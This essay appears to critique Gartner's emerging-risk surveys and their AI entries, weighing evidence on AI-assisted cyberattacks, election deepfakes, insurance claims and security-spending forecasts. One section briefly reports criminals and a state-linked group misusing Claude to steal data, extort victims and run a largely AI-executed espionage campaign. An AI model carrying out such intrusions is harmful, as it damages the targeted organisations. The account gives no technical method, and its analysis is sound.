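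OpenAI reached a similar view from its own records. In its October 2024 report, *Influence and Cyber Operations: An Update*, it described more than 20 operations it had disrupted that year and found no sign that its models had given attackers a meaningful breakthrough in creating new malware.

Jackson drew the opposite conclusion in November, writing that evidence suggested AI-assisted attacks were on the rise. Three of the main examples came from companies that sell security products:

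- HP had intercepted a malicious script in June that it thought was "highly likely" to have been written with generative AI, because the code was unusually tidy and a generative AI tool produced something similar.
- Vipre counted 20% more fraudulent business emails in the second quarter than a year earlier, and attributed two fifths of them to AI.
- Imperva counted an average of 569,884 "AI-driven attacks" a day on retail websites from April to September.

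HP's case is plausible, but it rests on the style of a single script. Vipre's figure depends on how reliably the company can tell an AI-written email from a human one, which the article doesn't explain. Imperva's total includes activity by bots that collect training data for AI models, so it is much broader than most readers would imagine. Jackson also cited Mandiant's count of 97 previously unknown software flaws exploited in 2023, up 56% from the year before, but that count does not show that AI helped find any of them.

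Mandiant sells security services too, so its staff had no commercial reason to play the threat down, which makes their statements more credible. Their account also conflicts less with Gartner's than it seems to, because Carmakal was talking about campaigns engineered by AI, while Gartner's label covered any harmful act that AI made easier, including a better-written fraudulent email. The risk was already real in 2024 under Gartner's broad definition, but it was still a prediction under the narrower one, which the word "attacks" more readily suggests.

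### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a study of how government-backed hackers and other groups had used its Gemini model. The study found that they worked faster with AI but had not gained new capabilities. By November 2025 Google was reporting malware that used AI models while it ran, though some of it was still experimental.

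Anthropic's reports describe a bigger change. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who had used its Claude model to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and had then turned to extortion. *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, published that November, described an operation against about 30 targets by a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and said that a small number of the intrusions had succeeded. An AI laboratory can see misuse of its own models in more detail than anyone else can, but it sees little of what attackers do with other companies' models. Anthropic also did not name the targets, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

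The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also forecast a growing threat from AI in its 2025 assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws, and almost certain that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. These are forecasts, so they do not show how many attacks had already involved AI.

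Carmakal's prediction came true within about 18 months, when Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. General incident counts are mixed evidence of how much damage resulted. Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* reports that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. In April 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, put the rate at about four a week, roughly unchanged since October, and attributed most of the incidents to hostile states, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). None of these totals separates out the incidents that involved AI.

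Cyber insurance losses moved in the other direction at Allianz Commercial (2025), falling a year after 83% of respondents to Gartner's survey had chosen AI-enhanced attacks. The insurer received about 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, in line with a year earlier, but their overall severity fell by more than half and claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent. It credits large businesses' spending on security for part of the improvement. Allianz's policyholders are not typical of all companies, but they are the kind of companies whose risk managers answer Gartner's survey.

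In July 2026, six months after its own survey ranked AI second, Allianz still found few losses that it could confidently attribute to AI. According to its report *AI Risk*, AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. Allianz adds that AI's role in an incident is often impossible to prove, so the true losses may be higher. That caution is fair, although Allianz sells insurance against the risk. The difficulty of proving AI's role also means that claims data could fail to reveal a real problem for years.

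### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

AI-assisted misinformation ranked second in Gartner's 1Q24 survey. Countries with about half the world's population held national elections that year. Several groups later tried to measure how much AI-generated content had circulated, and all found less than many people had feared.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during major elections that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed cases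 compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

All three have gaps. Counts of viral cases miss whatever spread in private messages, fact-checkers rate only a fraction of what people post, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low number. But they were produced with different methods and for different reasons, and all three would have to be badly wrong to miss a large amount of AI content.

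Studies of elections cannot settle whether Gartner's respondents were wrong, because Gartner did not ask them about elections. Its label covers harm to companies, for example from a fabricated statement attributed to a chief executive or an invented product recall. One such item can harm a company even in a year when AI has no visible effect on any vote. Judging that harm would require a count of corporate cases.

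### Early warning or echo

On a favourable reading of the attack ranking, risk managers anticipated the danger. They ranked AI-enhanced attacks first in early 2024, when Mandiant had not yet seen an AI-engineered campaign, and detailed reports of such campaigns appeared about 18 months later.

In January 2024 the NCSC had already published its judgment that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Carmakal and most of the security industry expected the same. Respondents who agreed with the experts were sensible to do so, but their agreement added little to the NCSC's published assessment.

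The later rankings fit neither reading well. AI-enhanced malware dropped out of Gartner's top five in 2Q25, and no risk of AI-assisted attack returned to it until 2Q26. Anthropic published both of its reports during that gap. A good early warning would not have lost the risk just before the evidence arrived, and a ranking that simply followed headlines should have included it again by the end of 2025. The most likely explanation is that Gartner's staff changed the labels and the list, which would make the series a poor record of what respondents believed about attacks over time.

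Later attacks could not prove that respondents had foreseen them, even if the label had stayed the same, because someone can put a risk in their top ten for being disastrous while thinking it improbable. Gartner also did not define an event that would count as the risk coming true. For example, "higher borrowing costs" ranked fourth by frequency in 4Q23. The US Federal Reserve did not raise rates again and began cutting them in September 2024, so the worry looks mistaken if it was about further increases but justified if it was about loans staying expensive. With 20 risks in every report and no such definitions, some will always seem prophetic in hindsight, and nobody counts the others.

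The time frame score is the closest thing to a forecast in the data. AI-enhanced attacks averaged 1.59 in 2Q24, between the bands for under one year (1) and one to two years (2). For that average, at least 41% of the ratings must have been in the first band, and at least about 70% must have placed the risk within two years, or by about mid-2026. Reports of AI-assisted attacks did appear before then, but respondents were rating the risk to their own companies, and Gartner has not published how many of those companies were attacked.

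A fair test would need a stated probability, a deadline and a measurable outcome. Gartner could ask each respondent how likely their company is to lose more than $1 million to a cyberattack before the end of 2027, then ask in 2028 whether it had. If 300 people gave an average probability of 10%, about 30 should report such a loss. Gartner could grade the answers with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who said 80% would score 0.04 if the loss occurred and 0.64 if it did not, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

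The respondents' forecasts would also need to be compared with a baseline, such as a forecast that losses will continue at last year's rate. AI's role would be the hardest part to include because Allianz can rarely establish it. One solution is to ask separately about all costly attacks and about those in which an outside investigator finds that the attacker used AI. The NCSC's 2025 assessment already partly meets this standard because it includes likelihood terms and a 2027 date, but it does not specify how large an increase in attacks would count.

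## How the rankings were used to argue for spending

Gartner, software vendors and advisory firms have used Gartner's survey results to urge companies to act on AI risks. But the survey doesn't estimate how likely a loss is, how large it would be or how much of it spending would prevent, and a company needs those estimates to decide how much to spend. Public documents show the argument appearing in press releases and then on sales pages, but they don't show whether it influenced any company's budget.

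### Gartner's own advice

When Gartner announced the 2Q23 results in August 2023, it gave little specific advice on generative AI. It discussed intellectual property, data privacy and cybersecurity, but its only recommendation would cost a company no more than a training session. Gartner advised teaching corporate leaders to be cautious and open about using the tools, so that staff would not leak secrets or infringe someone else's rights.

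Following the advice that came with the 2Q26 results would cost more. Gartner told companies to reassess how much damage cyber risks could do, update their risk appetite (how much risk they are willing to accept), tighten controls on suppliers, and patch software faster with automated fixes. It didn't say what these steps would cost or estimate the losses they would prevent. Respondents considered their companies relatively well prepared for AI discovery of software flaws, but Gartner warned that AI might still outpace their defences. Gartner would presumably have given the same advice if respondents had reported low preparedness.

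Both releases direct readers to the client report and the free edition. In 2023 Gartner also offered a webinar on generative AI, and in 2026 it advertised conferences in Texas and London with the theme "From Risk Insight to Action". Gartner promised viewers of its free webinar *The Top 20 Emerging Risks, 3Q25* (2025) ways to present emerging risks to senior leaders and boards.

### Tying a new risk to old ones

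Gartner has doubted that a ranking is enough to make executives act. In late 2025 it warned on the report's download page that when risk managers present a ranked list, senior management tends to focus on how the list was made instead of on the risks. More precise estimates would not necessarily help, because executives may be unwilling to spend on risks whose full potential is not yet evident. Gartner advised risk managers to order the list by specific consequences for the business and to agree on these with the managers concerned.

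The warning was gone by December 2026, when Gartner was promoting the report as a "benchmarked view" with "executive-ready" diagrams. Gartner may simply have rewritten a marketing page, but the old text was more useful to a risk manager.

In its 3Q25 release, Gartner reported that 72% of ERM leaders considered timely action highly important, but only 15% felt confident about deciding what information to highlight. In a summary of its September 2025 conference, Gartner (2025) said it was getting harder to prompt action through risk reports and advised tying them to upcoming business decisions.

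The 2Q24 free edition offers a method for doing something similar. Gartner calls a risk an "amplifier" if it makes other risks more likely or more damaging. The method has four steps:

1. The risk team maps its top emerging risks by how much harm each would do and how closely it connects to the others.
2. The team traces worst-case chains of events through the map to find the amplifiers.
3. It matches each amplifier to risks already on the company's register, the formal list of risks that the company manages.
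4. It asks the manager responsible for each of those risks whether the amplifier is changing it and whether the current plan is adequate. If the plan falls short, they work out changes and propose them to the executive committee.

In its example, Gartner links AI-enhanced malicious attacks to business continuity (service disruption and loss of confidential data), reputation (loss of confidence in the brand and fines for data breaches) and talent (gaps in critical skills and training). An executive who would put off a decision about a hypothetical AI attack may find it harder to ignore a weakness in a business continuity plan that the company already pays for.

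Gartner also describes how a company, given the pseudonym GraySpring, narrowed more than 20 emerging risks to four amplifiers. GraySpring looked for risks that were already affecting some part of the business, that executives or risk owners had raised and were willing to tackle, and that bore on at least three existing risks.

The best part of the method is the conversation with the responsible manager, because the manager may see no change and expect none, in which case the team just keeps watching. The conversation also adds evidence about the company itself, which the survey lacks.

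The rest of the method is less convincing. Gartner labels its maps "illustrative" and does not derive the links from survey data, so they are not evidence that AI attacks amplify other risks more than a recession would. GraySpring prefers risks that executives already want to tackle, which are the easiest to fund but may not be the largest. A team that adds up the damage under each heading could also count the same incident three times, because one ransomware attack could interrupt service, expose data and lead to a fine.

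By 4Q24 Gartner had reserved the amplifier assessment, like the regional results, for the full client report.

### Attention and "overinvestment"

The 2Q24 free edition also includes a chart that compares each risk's score with the average level of attention it receives, according to respondents. Gartner divides the chart at the median of each measure, which produces four groups:

| | Lower risk score | Higher risk score |
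|---|---|---|
| **More attention** | Potential overinvestment | Prioritized risks |
| **Less attention** | Deprioritized risks | Potential blind spots |

AI-enhanced attacks, employee misuse of AI and AI-assisted misinformation scored higher than the other two AI risks, AI intellectual property control and misaligned AI ambition. Gartner appears to class attacks and employee misuse as prioritized, misinformation as a potential blind spot, intellectual property as potential overinvestment and misaligned ambition as deprioritized. If so, the chart gave companies no reason to pay more attention to AI-enhanced attacks, the top risk in the ranking, because companies were already prioritizing them.

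Gartner's use of medians also guarantees some of the result. With 20 risks, and ignoring ties, ten fall in the upper half for attention and ten in the upper half for score. If six high-scoring risks get little attention, then six low-scoring risks must get a lot. The number of "blind spots" therefore always equals the number of "potential overinvestments", even if companies neglect all 20 risks or overspend on all of them. If attention were unrelated to score, each group would have about five risks. The actual groups have four or six, which is close to chance.

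The chart also contains no spending data, so a risk that a board discusses every month but spends nothing on could count as potential overinvestment. A company can use the chart as a prompt to review its spending, but it is a poor reason to reallocate money.

### Vendors, advisers and boards

*Managing AI Security Risks*, a slide deck from the computer maker Lenovo, lists Gartner's 1Q24 release among its sources, under the correct title. The other sources are reports by the research firm Forrester and the consultancy Deloitte, and a page from the section of Lenovo's website that sells AI services. The list is evidence that the release reached sales material, but it doesn't show which claims rest on the survey, so it isn't evidence of how well Lenovo used the figures.

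AuditBoard, which sells software to audit and risk teams, used more of Gartner's material with less credit. Its *Emerging Risk Trends in 2024* (2024) attributes the definition of an emerging risk to Gartner but presents "mass generative AI availability" and "cloud concentration risk" as pressing risks without mentioning the survey. Those labels and two others in the introduction match four of the top five risks in Gartner's 4Q23 survey. The description of the generative AI risk is also almost word for word the same as the one in Gartner (2023), with "the business's ability" in place of "organizational ability".

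AuditBoard gives no Gartner percentages and doesn't tell readers that the list comes from a survey of risk managers. It also misreports the World Economic Forum's 2024 survey, writing that 66% of respondents ranked extreme weather as the top risk. Respondents could choose several risks, and 66% included extreme weather. Cybersecurity Dive made the same mistake with Gartner's 80% figure.

AuditBoard makes its sales pitch two months later in *Preparing For Emerging Risks With Proactive Strategies* (2024). The article repeats the same pressing risks, although Gartner had by then published a new top five without generative AI availability or cloud concentration. It names a weak risk culture, overstretched staff and inadequate tools as obstacles to managing such risks, recommends "connected risk technology" for all three, and invites readers to schedule a demo. AuditBoard's *Tracking the Untrackable*,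 the guide that both articles promote, makes the same recommendation.

Such software gathers risk reports in one place and assigns follow-up tasks, which may well save a risk team time. AuditBoard uses the AI risks to make the purchase seem urgent, but the software does little about them directly. For example, it would not stop an employee from pasting confidential data into a chatbot.

Schneider Downs followed Gartner's report more closely, naming it and giving its definitions before describing the firm's own risk advisory services. The firm's one clear error was writing that soft ransomware targets emerged in 4Q24, when they had ranked second in 2Q24.

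No public source shows that the survey caused any company to spend money, and no board paper citing it appears to be public. Companies rarely publish their board papers, so this does not rule out private influence. The closest public evidence that the survey reached company boards is a copy of Gartner's 2Q24 edition on the website of India's Independent Director's Databank, a register of people who serve or want to serve on boards.

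Companies did devote more money and effort to AI risks. The consulting firm BCG reports that cybersecurity spending grew by 12% in 2025, above the expected 7%, and that budgets are still rising, largely because companies need to secure their AI systems. When Gartner (2024) surveyed 102 heads of internal audit in August 2023, three of the six risks with the largest increases in audit coverage were related to AI. Companies' own adoption of AI would be reason enough for both increases, without Gartner's ranking. Gartner also published its first ranking of generative AI that same August, too late to explain much of the auditors' response.

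### Forecasts of AI security spending

Gartner uses the name AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management) for the practices and tools that keep AI systems reliable, secure and within the rules. In its latest forecast, Gartner (2026) instead uses the label "securing AI" and expects this market to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner published the forecast one day after the 2Q26 ranking but did not cite the survey in it.

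Two earlier Gartner forecasts cover related categories. In January, Gartner (2026) estimated spending on "AI cybersecurity", and in February it published *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026).

| Forecast | Category | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI cybersecurity | $51.3 billion | $86.0 billion in 2027 |
| February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million | Over $1 billion by 2030 |
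| August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion | $4.8 billion in 2027 |
| August 2026 | AI governance platforms (part of securing AI) | $275 million | $462 million in 2027 |

The figure for AI cybersecurity is 18 times the figure for securing AI, presumably because it includes security products that use AI as well as products that protect AI. The August estimate for governance in 2026 is 44% below the February estimate. Gartner may have cut its estimate, or "governance platforms" may be a narrower category than "governance". Almost half of the August total is in an "other" category that Gartner does not explain. A budget request that cites "Gartner's AI security forecast" therefore needs to give the category and the month.

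In February, Gartner based its case for governance platforms on regulation, not on the survey. It predicted that by 2030 fragmented AI regulation would quadruple and cover 75% of the world's economies. At the 2025 conference, Gartner's Viktoria Boyle had recommended a fairly economical response, which was to build one set of controls around a common set of obligations that, according to Gartner, appears in around 80% of existing AI legislation.

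The products in the August forecast mostly protect a company's own AI systems and control how employees use AI. They are relevant to shadow AI and agentic AI, but they would do little to stop a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails or find a flaw in an old server. A vendor who cited the 83% for AI-enhanced attacks alongside the $4.8 billion forecast would be using fear of those attacks to sell products that mostly address other risks.

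Gartner earns money from both sides of this market. Its contracts were worth about $5.3 billion in mid-2026, according to Gartner (2026). Technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of contract value in its 2024 annual report. Gartner also rates vendors in its Magic Quadrants, which compare competing suppliers, and AuditBoard advertises in a website banner that Gartner named it a "Leader" in one.

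Gartner can sell advice on AI, which is a good reason to check its claims but does not prove that its ranking is biased. It can also sell advice on tariffs, and it ranked trade or slow growth above every AI risk in the last three surveys of 2025. Gartner has also warned against buying on hype. *Gartner Hype Cycle for AI and Cybersecurity*, a promotional page from the security vendor Cynet, quotes Gartner's complaint that investments are "influenced more by excitement than by proven results". If Gartner's interests distort the survey at all, they probably favour new risks, since a quarterly report is easier to sell when the list keeps changing.

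### From a percentage to a budget

"Most risk executives cite this risk, so we should spend money on it" is a weak argument even if the percentage is right. As a simple test, a protective measure is worth buying if

(p₀ × L₀) − (p₁ × L₁) > C

where p₀ and L₀ are the yearly probability and size of a loss without the measure, p₁ and L₁ are the same with it, and C is its yearly cost.

Suppose a system for detecting cloned voices costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance of a fraudulent payment. One company has a 4% chance each year of losing $1 million, so its expected loss is $40,000 and the system reduces that by $20,000. Another has a 20% chance of losing $5 million, so its expected loss is $1 million and the system reduces that by $500,000. Only the second company should buy it. Risk managers at both companies could reasonably put AI-enhanced attacks in their top ten, and the system would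 still not be worth buying for the first company if every survey respondent had named those attacks.

A company that could not survive a large loss may sensibly pay more than this test allows, as people do when they buy insurance. But it would still need to estimate the size and probability of the loss, and to know whether the measure works. Gartner came closest to such a test in its 3Q24 release, with advice that would also suit AI risks. It advised companies facing political and legal risks to work out whether acting early would reduce a risk's likelihood or impact, and to look for "specific, cost-effective actions".

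Rankings are easier to defend as a way to decide what to discuss. No risk team can assess everything, and a list drawn from about 300 peers is an easy way to notice what it has missed. Writing in *Emerging Risks for C-Suite from Gartner* on the forum of ISC2, an association of security professionals, dcontesti found the 4Q24 risk map "most useful when talking to others about Risk". If a company has never asked how AI might speed up attacks on its unpatched systems, the 2Q26 ranking is a good reason to discuss the question for an afternoon, and that discussion might produce the estimates a budget needs.

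Norman Marks, who writes about risk management, took a similar view of the 1Q26 ranking. He found the AI entries encouraging and thought the list was closer than other surveys to what should concern an effective chief risk officer. He called it "a decent start" but considered some of the definitions too narrow. The definition of the AI workforce risk, for example, left out the possibility that companies would dismiss the wrong people.

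Marks also asked what operating managers would name as the top risks to their daily decisions. He expected them to have more immediate concerns, although he thought four of the five risks should worry them too. A risk team would need to consult these managers before requesting money, since they know which systems the company depends on and what an interruption would cost.
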